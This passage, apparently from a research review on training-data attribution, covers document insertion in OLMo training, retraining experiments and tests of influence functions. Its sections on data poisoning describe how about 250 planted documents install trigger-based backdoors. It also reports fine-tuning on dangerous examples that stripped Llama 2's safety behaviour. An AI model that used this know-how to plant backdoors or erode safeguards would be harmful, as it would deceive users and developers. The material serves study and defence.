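About 90% of the inserted tokens came from arXiv papers, so the new model was trained on more text with the vocabulary and layout of papers in general. Wikipedia pages outside the inserted set gained 0.0107, and StackExchange posts 0.0066. These gains are much larger than the average difference of 0.0001 between two official AI2 runs that differ only in the order of their data. However, Banaei and colleagues can't rule out that hardware differences contributed, and they don't claim that the gains rise with the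 number of tokens inserted from each source.

The cohort sizes imply about 7,000 inserted copies of arXiv papers. If each copy contributed equally to this spillover and the contributions added up, one copy raised the log-probability of an average held-out paper by 0.000006 nats per token. That is about 1/4,000 of a paper's effect on its own log-probability, though the combined spillover from all the copies is larger than that effect.

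Without the matched partners, the estimated effect of insertion would have been roughly twice as large. The error can be worse when the comparison documents come from another source. When Banaei and colleagues used StackExchange posts as the comparison for sets of 13 arXiv papers that had not been inserted, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data in more than 99.9% of trials.

### More exposures, and more time to forget

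For some of the arXiv pairs, the researchers inserted the chosen paper up to 32 times:

| Exposures | Effect (nats per token) | Fall in perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0232 | 2.3% |
| 2 | 0.0396 | 3.9% |
| 4 | 0.0802 | 7.7% |
| 8 | 0.1593 | 14.7% |
| 16 | 0.3281 | 28.0% |
| 32 | 0.7258 | 51.6% |

The effect is almost proportional to the number of exposures. It must level off eventually, because the loss can't fall below zero, but these results show no clear sign of that. The groups are fairly small, with about 100 pairs at each level from 2 to 16 exposures and 40 pairs at 32. For another 60 pairs, Banaei and colleagues put four copies within 1% of the run, and the effect was 0.0757, close to the 0.0802 for four copies spread more widely.

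In the finished model, documents inserted early in mid-training had about the same effect as those inserted late. Checkpoints saved during training show that the early documents' effect had peaked higher and then faded more. For documents inserted before update 4,000, the average effect peaked at 0.0843 and fell to 21% of that by the end, or about 0.018. For those inserted after update 20,000, it peaked at 0.0217 and fell to 82% of that, also about 0.018.

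The learning rate explains the difference in the peaks. It fell steadily to zero during mid-training, so an early document changed the parameters more, but more training followed to undo the change. These differences happened to cancel almost exactly. The 21% figure is an upper limit on how much of the effect survived, because the first checkpoint came on average 495 updates after the insertion, by which time some of the effect had probably faded.

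Wei and colleagues also inserted texts at different phases of training, in six models with a billion parameters, and found that the models could forget texts that didn't appear again. They recommend placing sensitive data early in training. Doing so in the OLMo run would have made almost no difference to the finished model, so the advice seems to depend on the learning-rate schedule.

The effect largely survived the stages after mid-training. Banaei and colleagues put both models through AI2's full recipe of instruction tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The average effect fell to 0.0155 after instruction tuning, rose to 0.0199 after preference tuning, and was 0.0196 at the step that matches AI2's released chat model, which is 89% of its value before these stages. But a pair's effect before these stages only weakly predicted its effect afterwards,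 with a correlation of 0.32.

### From likelier words to known facts

A model can become slightly better at predicting a document without being able to answer a question about it. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024; not the Chang behind TrackStar) studied what happens between these two stages. They resumed pretraining earlier OLMo models from saved checkpoints and inserted passages about invented things, such as the fortieth government of Mars, that could not have been in the original training data. They inserted each passage once, ten times in the same words, or ten times in different words, with 100 training steps between exposures.

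Each passage came with three kinds of test. The first repeated a sentence from the passage and measured the probability the model gave to its final words. The second did the same with a paraphrase of the sentence, and the third required the model to combine information from several sentences.

The probability of the right words jumped after each exposure and then declined. The jump was largest for the original sentence and smallest for the combinations. Repeating identical text gave a larger gain than paraphrasing it, but the model also forgot it faster, so the two gains were about equal by step 2,000. The model with 7 billion parameters gained more per exposure than the one with 1 billion. Longer pretraining did not increase the gain, which was about the same for checkpoints taken after 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens.

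Chang and colleagues conclude that a model acquires a fact through many small gains, each partly lost before the next. This would explain why models know so little about rare subjects, since gains can't accumulate if each vanishes before the next mention.

A model can need many exposures to a fact before a gain in probability leads to a correct answer. In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026), models with 360 million parameters answered multiple-choice questions about invented facts. Their accuracy rose steeply over the first 300 or so exposures and levelled off at around 1,000 exposures. *Rewriting History* (2025) reports that adding documents relevant to a real fact consistently helped models learn it, but didn't guarantee that they would.

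### When 250 documents are enough

Research on data poisoning, the deliberate planting of harmful training examples, has found a much more dramatic effect than the small, gradual ones described so far. This work is often about backdoors, behaviours that a model shows only when a certain trigger phrase appears in its input.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested a backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish after a trigger. They pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's data. The standard amount of training was about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

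One hundred documents didn't produce the backdoor, but 250 did at every model size. When the trigger was present, the perplexity of the generated text rose by more than 200, and text is visibly degraded after a rise of only 50. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest. The effect changed little even though the share was about 22 times smaller.

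Larger models can learn more from each example, which might have offset the dilution. But when Souly and colleagues trained their two smaller model sizes on half and on double the standard amount of text, the number of poisoned documents still mattered much more than their share. The same was true for a second backdoor, which makes a model switch from English to German, and in a fine-tuning experiment. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor.

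The figure of 250 documents was measured for one simple behaviour. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tried to plant a more complex one, and the success rate stayed close to zero even with thousands of documents. *SilentCall* (2026) found that the number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data in fine-tuning, but it needed several times as many. The importance of the number has therefore held up better than any particular threshold.

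### Why the required dose might scale

*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) presents a theory inspired by these results. It analyses a single artificial neuron that sorts points into two classes. A fraction π of one class has the wrong label and carries a trigger, which is a shift of size α in a fixed direction. Seddik and Seddik study how large α must be for the backdoor to work as π shrinks.

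If the neuron is linear, training shifts its weights towards the trigger by an amount proportional to πα, where π is the fraction of training examples that are poisoned and α is the strength of the trigger. At test time the trigger shifts the input by α again, so its effect on the output is proportional to πα². To keep this effect constant, α must be proportional to π^(−1/2). With a hundredth as many poisoned examples, the trigger would have to be ten times as strong.

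The attack works better on a neuron that can learn new features, because the neuron can develop a detector that responds to the square of the shift. The effect then grows as πα⁴. To keep the effect constant, α only has to grow as π^(−1/4), so a hundredfold reduction in poisoned examples needs a trigger 3.2 times as strong. Seddik and Seddik found the same advantage for feature learning in experiments with synthetic data and small images.

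This makes the result for language models less surprising but doesn't quite predict it. When the share falls by a factor of 22, the theory still requires a trigger about 2.2 times as strong, but Souly and colleagues found a similar effect without strengthening the trigger. It's also unclear what α would mean for a phrase in a text.

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, study how much a share ε of bad data worsens a model's predictions on ordinary text. As in the influence function, a small share of bad data moves the parameters by an amount proportional to ε. If the model was at the minimum of its loss on clean text, where the slope is zero, this change raises that loss only in proportion to ε², so a tenth as much bad data would raise it by a hundredth as much.

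The loss on a particular query usually has a nonzero slope at that point, so it changes in proportion to ε. When the share of bad data is small, the data can therefore affect one query far more than the model's average performance.

In the pretraining runs of Halder and colleagues, the damage followed a non-integer power of ε, which such a smooth theory cannot produce. They derive non-integer powers from a simplified regression model whose data contain rare, extreme values. The damage grows as ε^(q/(q+2)) when the number of parameters grows along with the data, and as ε^(2−2/q) when data are plentiful, where q describes how quickly values become rarer as they get more extreme. For q = 4, cutting the share of bad data to a tenth divides the damage by 4.6 in the first case and by 32 in the second. The theory covers general damage and does not give the number of documents that a backdoor requires.

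### Small averages and large effects

One document lowers its own perplexity by only 2%, yet 250 documents can install a new behaviour, partly because the effects of consistent documents add up. Raising an output's probability from one in a million to one half requires increasing its log-probability by 13.1 nats, or 0.052 nats per document across 250 documents. That is only about 2.4 times the average per-token effect of one exposure in the OLMo experiment. The comparison is rough because it ignores forgetting and compares one particular output with an average over ordinary tokens, but no single document would need to have an unusually large effect.

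The effect of the added documents also depends on how much other text competes with them. Suppose the model is just a table of counts, like the one in the first section. If 250 sentences complete a phrase in one way and a million complete it in another, the model gives the first completion a probability of about 0.025%. If the phrase appears only in those 250 sentences, the probability is 100%, however large the rest of the corpus is. A trigger phrase is like the second case. Most of what a model learns from an ordinary arXiv paper is closer to the first, because the model can learn much the same things from thousands of other papers.

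The choice of measurement also widens the gap. Banaei and colleagues measured probabilities, which can shift by tiny amounts, while Souly and colleagues measured generated text, which may hardly change until the new continuation is likely enough to appear. The first 100 documents may well have shifted the probabilities too.

Unlike a table of counts, however, language models forget. Wei and colleagues trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens, and randomly assigned how many times each text appeared, from 0 to 256. They found that memorisation depends on a text's frequency relative to the size of the corpus. For example, models memorise a password that appears once in a small corpus better than the same password appearing once in a large one. This seems to contradict Souly and colleagues, who found that the absolute count matters rather than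 the relative frequency.

The results may differ because the experiments measured different outcomes. If 250 documents are well above the number needed for a visible backdoor, moderate dilution won't noticeably weaken it, whereas memorisation of a passage has no such margin. Testing this explanation would require measuring both outcomes in the same models, over the same range of corpus sizes.

### A campaign on Wikipedia

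The same questions arise for text that people publish for their own reasons. Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck (*Small edits, large models*, 2026) studied 125 edits by the Pro-Animal Wikipedians, volunteers who add sourced material on animal welfare to articles about restaurants, supermarkets, politicians and other subjects. They conclude, based on both estimates and actual training, that the campaign measurably shapes how language models handle these topics.

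Researchers used TrackStar to estimate influence in a model with 8 billion parameters, matching each of 36 sections on animal welfare with another section from the same article. For questions about animal welfare, the welfare sections made up 68% of the five highest-scoring documents, compared with 52% for other questions about the same companies and people. This shows that the gradients distinguish the topics, but not that the edits changed the model.

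The other estimate used MAGIC, the method that works backwards through a training run, on a model with 1 billion parameters. Brazilek and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 118 welfare sections and 118 random pieces of Wikipedia, using five orderings of the data. In all five, the ten documents with the most estimated influence on the welfare questions were edits by the group. A check that left out subsets of the documents agreed with the estimated ranking. But the random pieces were mostly on other subjects, so any text on animal welfare might have ranked as high.

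The direct evidence comes from fine-tuning two copies of that model, one on the welfare sections and one on the random pieces. On the welfare text, the first copy had a perplexity of 8.4, against 12.4 for the second and 11.9 for the original model. The abstract describes this text as held out, but the methods section describes testing both copies on the two sets of text used for training. If the methods section is right, the result shows that a model gets better at predicting text it has just trained on. It doesn't show an effect on predicting new text about animal welfare, or on what a chatbot would say about the subject.

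To support the claim that the edits have already shaped the largest commercial models, Brazilek and colleagues argue that dilution should shrink the effect only two- to fivefold compared with their own setup, because developers give Wikipedia extra weight and other websites repeat the same facts. But the edits made up half or all of the fine-tuning data in that setup, whereas they would be a tiny fraction of pretraining data. The fall in perplexity from 11.9 to 8.4 is about 0.35 nats per token, or 16 times the effect of one exposure in OLMo's mid-training. The edits may well have some influence on commercial models, but these experiments don't measure how much.

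### What insertion cannot show

The effect of an inserted text can depend on the rest of the corpus, so testing examples one at a time can miss how they interact. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning on a small set of poisoned examples sometimes failed to produce a backdoor, but the same examples reliably produced one when mixed with clean examples that had the same task and format. The clean examples helped the model learn that the trigger distinguished the poisoned examples.

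Even the OLMo experiment inserted all its documents together, so it measures their average effect when the others are also present. It covers only one model, with a billion parameters, in the last part of its training on general text. Banaei and colleagues did not have the budget to repeat training on the preceding 4 trillion tokens, where a single exposure might have a larger or smaller effect.

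Researchers often insert invented facts and odd trigger phrases because these appear nowhere else in the data. This makes it easy to attribute an effect to the inserted text, but it also makes that text unlike most of what a model learns from.

Inserting text also can't identify which existing documents caused a trained model's behavior. For example, adding one more page that gives the boiling point of water may have almost no effect, even if the model learned the figure entirely from such pages.

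## Experiments that remove examples and train again

Researchers can test whether a model learned the boiling point of water from certain pages by deleting those pages and training the model again. This works fairly well for large groups of documents, but the effect of removing a single example is usually smaller than the random difference between two training runs.

### Noise between runs

In *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023) compared the effect of leaving out one example with the random variation between training runs. They trained small image classifiers on only 150 handwritten digits or 500 photographs, which made it practical to remove each image in turn. For each version of the training set, they trained ten models from different random starts and used five checkpoints from each.

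They then tested whether removing each training image changed the loss on each test image by more than the noise. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if removal had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. The average p-value was 0.331 for the digits and 0.692 for the photographs. (If no image had any effect, a well-calibrated test would average 0.5, so the 0.692 suggests this test is probably too cautious.) Pairs with a clear and stable effect existed but were rare.

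When every run started from the same parameters and only the order of the data varied, the averages fell to 0.025 and 0.487, but the result then holds only for that starting point. Larger models were also noisier. Even with a fixed start, the average for the digits rose from 0.025 with a two-layer network to 0.786 with a vision transformer.

More runs reduce the noise only slowly. If results vary between runs with standard deviation σ, comparing t runs with the example to t runs without it gives a standard error of σ√(2/t). If the effect is a tenth of σ, reducing the standard error to half the effect takes 800 runs with the example and 800 without it.

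Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* that leave-one-out is "not broken, just noisy". They treat each training run as a draw from a probability distribution over models, which the training set determines. They define an example's influence as the change in this distribution when the example is removed. The usual leave-one-out effect is the change in the distribution's mean.

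Removing an example can also change how much predictions vary between training runs. In a toy regression problem, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that removing one data point shifted the average prediction only modestly but made the predictions vary far more. They also found handwritten digits whose removal made the models more consistent with little change in the mean. Measuring only average effects would miss these examples.

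Randomness in training also affects how to judge influence estimates. A method may correctly predict how the distribution of results changes, yet its estimates may correlate poorly with the result of a single retraining, because that result depends mostly on chance.

### Using every run for every example

Leave-one-out retraining is wasteful because each run without an example provides information about that example only. For 50,000 images, estimating every effect to within a standard deviation of 0.1 would take millions of runs. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, instead trained each model on a random 70% of the images. For any image, they could then compare the models that had trained on it with those that had not:

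influence of i on q = accuracy on q with i in the subset − accuracy on q without it

The same models are used to estimate the effect of every image. Of 4,000 models, about 2,800 are trained with a given image and 1,200 without it, which gives a standard error of at most 1.7 percentage points. The estimate is the average effect of adding the image to a random subset of the other images, which is slightly different from the effect of adding it to all of them. Larger subsets are closer to the full set, but leave fewer models without the image to compare with.

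On CIFAR-100, a standard set of small photographs in 100 classes, Feldman and Zhang found 1,015 pairs in which one training image raised the accuracy on one test image by at least 15 percentage points. To check this, they trained again without the training images in these pairs. Accuracy on the test images in the pairs fell from 72% to 45%. Overall accuracy fell by 2.5 points, nearly all of it from the same test images. Single examples can therefore have a large effect on accuracy, but mostly for a few closely related test examples. The pairs with the highest influence were usually near-duplicates or photos from the same series.

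Feldman and Zhang also tried a shortcut that was 720 times faster. They trained the full network once, then retrained only its last layer on each subset. They found 38 strongly memorised images this way, compared with 18,099 by full retraining. Most of the influence had already passed into the earlier layers, which the shortcut left unchanged.

### Counterfactual memorisation

Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) applied the same design to text in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*. They define a document's counterfactual memorisation as its influence on itself, measured by how much more often models predict its next token correctly if they trained on it than if they didn't. They used three collections, one each of news, web pages and Wikipedia articles. For each collection, they trained 400 models with about 112 million parameters, each on a random quarter of 2.1 million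 documents.

In the news collection, unusual texts such as articles in capital letters, tables and pages in several languages scored highest. One article in capitals scored 0.65, meaning that training on it raised the share of its tokens that models predicted correctly by 65 percentage points. Reports of specific events typically scored in the middle. One website's posts about stock options, generated from a template, scored about 0.04, because a model could learn the template from the other posts.

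Among documents with near-duplicates, those with more copies tended to have lower counterfactual memorisation scores (a correlation of −0.39), even though models are more likely to recite text they have seen many times. The scores are lower because a model that didn't train on one copy probably trained on another. When each model trains on a quarter of the data, a model that didn't see a given document has a 76% chance of having seen at least one of five duplicates, and a 94% chance with ten. Counterfactual memorisation therefore measures only what a model could not have learned from other documents.

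Zhang and colleagues then measured the influence of each training document on texts that no model had trained on. For most of these texts, every document had an influence close to zero. The largest influence, 0.38, was that of a news article on a copy of itself at a slightly different URL. A report of an ice hockey game had an influence of 0.07 on a differently worded report of the same game. When the influence was below 0.02, the document and the text had no noticeable relationship.

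These effects are large partly because each model trained on its data 60 times, although overfitting began after about five passes. In the OLMo experiment, a single exposure in mid-training had a much smaller effect.

### Predicting the result of training

Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, used subsets to predict what a model would do without having to train it. A datamodel is a formula for one query that takes a list of the examples in a training set and returns the expected output:

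predicted output = w₀ + sum of w_i over the examples i in the training set

Each weight w_i in the formula is the amount by which including example i is assumed to change the output. The formula does not use the content of the examples.

To fit the weights for CIFAR-10, a similar set with ten classes, Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 classifiers, each on a random half of the 50,000 training images. At 17 seconds per model, this took about a week on a machine with eight GPUs. The formulas predicted the margin, which is the model's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any wrong class. Ilyas and colleagues also penalised large weights, so that most images would have no effect on a given query. Formulas fitted to 10,000 models with this penalty predicted new results more accurately than formulas fitted to 300,000 models without it.

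On new random halves of the data, the predictions had a correlation above 0.99 with the actual margins, which were averaged over 100 models per subset to remove noise. A simple sum thus predicted the results of training surprisingly well. The formulas also predicted the effect of removing between 10 and 1,280 chosen images from the full training set, a harder task, with a correlation of 0.96.

Ilyas and colleagues then used the weights to find the training images that a correct answer depended on. They estimated that, for about half of the test images they examined, removing 250 or fewer training images would make the average model get the answer wrong. For a fifth of the test images, removing fewer than 40 would be enough. Retraining without the chosen images confirmed over 90% of these estimates. These answers therefore depended on small groups of images, even where no single image was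 essential.

Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, turned this approach into a test for other attribution methods, called the linear datamodeling score (LDS). Researchers train models on random subsets of the data and record their outputs on a query. They then add up the method's scores for the examples in each subset, and calculate how well these sums rank the actual outputs:

LDS = rank correlation(summed scores, actual outputs)

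Suppose a method gives three examples the scores 3, 1 and −2. The three pairs then have sums of 4 (first and second), 1 (first and third) and −1 (second and third). If the actual outputs are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.7, the method ranks the best pair correctly but swaps the other two, and the LDS is 0.5. A perfect ranking has an LDS of 1, and random scores have an LDS of 0 on average.

Computing the LDS takes a few hundred models, far fewer than fitting a datamodel does. But it tests only the ranking, so a method that overestimates every effect tenfold can still get a perfect score. Mlodozeniec and colleagues point out that it ranks by average effects and misses changes in the spread. It also assumes that the effects of separate examples add up.

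### Why single effects do not add up

Suppose a model's accuracy on some question is 50% if it trains on neither of two duplicate documents, and 80% if it trains on either or both. Removing just one duplicate leaves accuracy at 80%, so each has a leave-one-out effect of zero. Removing both lowers accuracy by 30 percentage points.

The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, divides these 30 points between the documents. If the training examples are added one at a time, each gets credit for the change in accuracy when it joins, and its Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. Whichever duplicate comes first gets 30 points, and the other gets nothing. Each comes first in half of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of 15 points. The values of all examples add up to the difference in accuracy between training on everything and training on nothing.

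The subset designs give different answers, because the other copies may or may not be in the subset. If each copy is included independently, the points for each copy are as follows:

| Method | Two copies | Sum | Ten copies | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Random 70% subsets | 9 | 18 | 0.0006 | 0.006 |
| Random 50% subsets | 15 | 30 | 0.06 | 0.6 |
| Random 25% subsets | 22.5 | 45 | 2.3 | 22.5 |
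| Shapley value | 15 | 30 | 3 | 30 |

Removing all the copies causes a 30-point drop in both cases. With ten copies, the subset designs closest to leave-one-out detect almost none of the effect. Feldman and Zhang liken using subsets of half the data to the Shapley value, and these agree when there are two copies. But averaging over uniformly random subsets gives the Banzhaf value, a related measure whose values may not add up to the total. Deng and colleagues classify the Shapley and Banzhaf values as weighted marginal contributions. Both average an example's effect over many possible training sets, but they weight those sets differently.

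Examples can also depend on each other. If a model reaches 80% accuracy only when trained on both of two different documents, removing either one lowers accuracy by 30 points. The leave-one-out effects then add up to 60 points, twice the 30 points that the documents add together, while the Shapley values are again 15 each.

The Shapley value divides credit fairly, which may suit someone who has to pay the owners of the data. But it is a poor predictor of what happens when an example is removed. Deleting one of the two duplicates would still change nothing, even though its Shapley value is 15 points. Computing the value also takes a great deal of computation, because it requires results for training sets of every size. To measure a group's effect directly, researchers have to remove the whole group and train again.

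### Removing a construction from the language

Filtered-corpus experiments remove every sentence of a certain kind and train new models on the rest. *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena* (Misra and Mahowald, 2024) studied phrases like "a beautiful five days", which are odd because "a" normally goes with a singular noun. Models trained on a small corpus without the construction still generalised to it. They even handled it better than other models handled scrambled versions, such as "a five beautiful days", that they had been trained on.

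Misra and Mahowald then also removed related constructions. In one of these, a plural measure is treated as singular, as in "a few days is all we need". Removing such sentences made the unseen phrases 36.5% less likely on average. The models had apparently learned part of the rare construction from more common ones.

In 2024, Patil and colleagues filtered a range of grammatical phenomena out of 83 million words of Wikipedia. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, the models trained on the filtered text also learned from indirect evidence.

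In the same year, Oba and colleagues found the opposite when they added sentences with invented words to the training data. Some sentences gave direct evidence that a new word goes with "herself" by making it the subject of "loves herself". Others gave only indirect evidence, with a phrase such as "helping the child" between the new word and "loves herself". The models learned from the direct evidence but failed to generalise from the indirect evidence. Sindlinger and colleagues therefore ask whether the models in the filtering experiments learned the grammar, or whether leftover word combinations kept their accuracy slightly above chance.

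The experiments also differ in what the models had to learn. After filtering, a model still has millions of sentences containing the familiar words, but it learns an invented word only from the few sentences that researchers added. It could learn a general rule indirectly and still fail to learn how one new word behaves. Misra and Mahowald's second round of removals is the best evidence for generalisation because it identifies some of the text that helped the model learn the missing construction.

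### Removing facts

How well a model learns facts depends heavily on what researchers remove. Sindlinger and colleagues describe experiments from 2026 in which Nadkarni and colleagues retrained models after removing or anonymising mentions of particular people, places or things. This suppressed learning of facts about them. The experiments also tested removing only the passages that mention both halves of a fact, such as a city and its country, but those passages did not fully account for what the models learned.

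Christoph and colleagues also found in 2025 that models recalled some facts whose two halves never appeared together in the training text. They attribute this to transfer from related facts and to a bias toward certain answers. For instance, a model might correctly guess a person's birthplace from a surname common in one country, without ever having learned the fact.

If a model performs worse when trained without certain text, that text probably contributed to the original model's performance, as long as the drop exceeds both the variation between runs and the effect of removing the same amount of random text. If the model doesn't perform worse, the removed text may still have influenced the original model. The remaining text may have made up for the loss, or the filter may have missed some paraphrases.

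Removing a group of examples can take as few as two training runs, so it is feasible for larger models than the subset designs are. To test influence estimates, Sindlinger and colleagues trained models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, with and without particular grammatical constructions. They believe this is the largest such study of grammar. Their largest model was GPT-2 medium, which has about 350 million parameters. Olmo 3's pretraining used roughly a thousand times as much text as their study did.

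Zhang and colleagues trained 400 models for each collection, which took about as much computation as 100 runs on all of its documents. This would be infeasible for a large commercial model. The strongest effects they found mostly came from documents that shared long passages with the query. They suspect that more capable models would also show strong influence between documents that have similar meanings but no text in common.

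## Testing influence estimates where the answer is known

Retraining can also provide known answers for testing influence estimates. If a model has an ability after training on certain sentences and lacks it when trained without them, an influence estimate for that ability should identify those sentences. Sindlinger and colleagues built a test like this for grammar and facts. Other researchers have compared estimates with the results of retraining, or checked whether the estimates identify dangerous examples planted in fine-tuning data. These studies have reached quite different conclusions about how well influence estimates work.

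### Finding the sentences a model learned from

For each grammatical feature, Sindlinger and colleagues compared a model trained on the full corpus with one trained on a filtered corpus. They gave both models pairs of sentences that differ only in the feature, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". They kept the pairs where the full model gave the correct sentence a higher probability and the filtered model did not.

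The other features were "there" with a quantifier ("There are few cars", but not "There are all cars"), words like "anymore" that need a negation, and word order in questions ("Which girls ran?", but not "Which ran girls?"). For each pair, the researchers scored 5 million training sentences by their influence on the correct sentence minus their influence on the incorrect one. Precision at 10 is the share of the ten highest-scoring sentences that contain the feature. For the models trained on 5.6 billion tokens, it was as follows:

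| Feature | Pairs | Gradient similarity | TrackStar | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "There" with a quantifier | 69 | 76.7% | 77.8% | 85.5% |
| "Anymore" and similar words | 33 | 34.5% | 45.2% | 50.9% |
| Word order in questions | 191 | 37.1% | 15.4% | 50.4% |
| "Himself" and other reflexives | 354 | 11.9% | 20.1% | 30.3% |

K-FAC did better than TrackStar and gradient similarity on every grammatical feature. Gradient similarity, which ignores curvature, was usually the worst of the three, but it beat TrackStar on word order. In a smaller comparison, adding the eigenvalue correction to K-FAC raised its average precision only from 55.9% to 56.1%.

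The low result for reflexives may partly reflect a noisy answer key. Filtering cut accuracy on 1,000 reflexive pairs from 75.0% to 49.9%, a net loss of 251 pairs. The filtered model lost 354 pairs that the full model had right, so it must also have gained 103 that the full model had wrong. If chance alone can produce that many gains, it may also have caused a similar number of losses, and the removed sentences would not explain all 354. For "there" with a quantifier, the same calculation gives only one gain.

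BM25, the word-matching search formula, scored 100% on reflexives because subtracting the score for the incorrect sentence leaves only a search for the word "himself". BM25 matched the best influence method on word order but did worse on the other two features.

The subtraction also makes the test easier than most real uses, where nobody has a matching wrong sentence to subtract. Without the subtraction, the rankings were similar for "there" and for word order, but for reflexives and negation words, the influence on the correct sentence alone was not enough to find the feature.

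### What the other sentences contained

Most of the sentences that lacked the feature were still related to it. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" contains no reflexive, but it could help a model learn that a pronoun should agree with "boy". Sindlinger and colleagues found such partial cues for every feature, though their share varied with the feature and the amount of training data. Sentences that lower the precision may therefore still be relevant, but the experiment didn't remove the partial cues and retrain the model to see whether they mattered.

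Facts were harder to test. The researchers removed sentences that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland, and sentences that mentioned only one half if that name was fairly rare in the corpus. Accuracy still fell by only 3.7 percentage points on a corpus of openly licensed text and 3.2 on Wikipedia. This left 52 facts on the first corpus and 261 on Wikipedia that the full model had learned and the filtered model had not. TrackStar did best on these facts, but its precision was at most 35% and 26%, respectively.

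Among the ten sentences K-FAC ranked highest for each Wikipedia fact, only 19% mentioned both halves of the fact, while 66% mentioned just one. A model might use the sentences with one half to learn which answers are common, without learning the fact itself. The scoring rule counted a sentence like this, such as one about Warsaw alone, as a miss even if the filter had removed it as possible evidence for the fact. The reported precision may therefore understate how much of the removed evidence the methods found.

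Other results were probably artefacts. About 22% of the top sentences were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute this to rescaling every gradient to length one, which gives a single name in a very short text a lot of weight.

The ranking could also change a lot with details of the calculation. In a small check with 16 pairs per feature, the researchers compared random projection with the query compression that Grosse and colleagues had used to search for many queries at once. The two methods' rankings of the same sentences correlated at only 0.20 to 0.75. Precision differed by at most 6 points, so two lists can have similar precision but differ on which sentences mattered most.

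### A negative verdict from fine-tuning

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* that influence functions perform poorly in most settings, and they kept that conclusion in the version published in 2025. They fine-tuned two chat models with 7 billion parameters, Llama 2 and Mistral, using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. They then tested three ways of calculating influence: a plain gradient product, LiSSA, and DataInf, which approximates the inverse Hessian with less computation.

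In the first task, the fine-tuning data mixed ordinary instructions with 20 dangerous requests paired with compliant answers. After training on this mixture, Llama 2 complied with about 90% of dangerous requests, up from 0.24%. After training on only ordinary instructions, it complied with less than 1%, so the dangerous examples, as a group, caused the change. For each dangerous answer from the tuned model, Li and colleagues checked whether the training example ranked most influential was one of the 20 dangerous ones.

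The other tasks checked whether the top-ranked example belonged to the same category as the query, or contained the same backdoor trigger. As a baseline, the researchers compared the model's internal representations of the query and of each training example. These are the results for Llama 2:

| Task | Influence methods | Representation similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous examples, 50% of the data | 92.5–95.0% | 97.5% |
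| Dangerous examples, 8% of the data | 0.1–7.3% | 97.7% |
| Emotion, five categories | 26.7–33.2% | 88.5% |
| Sentence transformation, ten categories | 14.0–39.0% | 100% |
| Arithmetic, ten categories | 98.0–99.0% | 100% |
| Backdoor, one trigger | 72.0–73.0% | 100% |
| Backdoor, five triggers | 26.0–42.6% | 100% |

When 8% of the examples were dangerous, all three influence methods did worse on Llama 2 than picking at random, which would have been right 8% of the time. This could happen if a few ordinary examples with unusually large gradients ranked at the top for almost every query, whereas noise alone would not explain it.

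Representation similarity performed worse further down its ranking. In the 8% mixture, its top example for Mistral was dangerous in 96.0% of cases, but the method covered only 16.1% of the dangerous set. It also measures resemblance rather than an effect of training, so a similar text could score just as highly even if the model had never trained on it.

### Three explanations for the failure

Li and colleagues first attribute the poor results to the approximation of the inverse Hessian. In a very large model, most directions in parameter space have no curvature, so the damped score would be close to a plain product of gradients. This could explain why methods with and without the Hessian gave similar results.

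However, flat directions matter only if the gradients point along them. With the Gauss-Newton Hessian, the training examples' gradients lie entirely in directions that have some curvature. The Hessian drops out of the score only if the damping constant λ is large compared with the curvature in those directions, which depends on the choice of λ and not just on model size.

Their second explanation is that it's unclear when fine-tuning has converged. The influence methods' accuracy was poor and unstable across checkpoints, while representation similarity worked consistently. This fits Bae and colleagues' earlier finding that stopping before convergence creates a large gap between influence estimates and the results of retraining.

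The third problem, which Li and colleagues consider the most fundamental, is that changes in the parameters may not reflect changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning Llama 2 on ordinary instructions moved its parameters as far as fine-tuning it on dangerous examples (0.13 in both cases), but only the dangerous examples removed its safety behaviour. This shows that distance is a poor measure of influence. It is weaker evidence against influence functions, which multiply the movement by the query's gradient, so two moves of the same length can have very different effects on the query.

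### What better approximations can fix

Li and colleagues tested neither EK-FAC nor TrackStar, so their negative verdict may not apply to those methods. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, Hong and colleagues (2025) found that EK-FAC had a lower approximation error than ignoring curvature. Quirke and colleagues (2026) found that EK-FAC's estimates were closer than TrackStar's to the leave-one-out effect in fine-tuning. But Jaburi and colleagues (2025) found that EK-FAC often gave the same results as ignoring curvature, so a better Hessian approximation doesn't always help.

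Stronger evidence comes from methods that follow the training run. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared these methods' estimates with the actual effect of leaving an example out of one training step and replaying the rest of the run. Keeping the starting parameters and data order the same avoids most of the noise that makes ordinary leave-one-out effects hard to measure.

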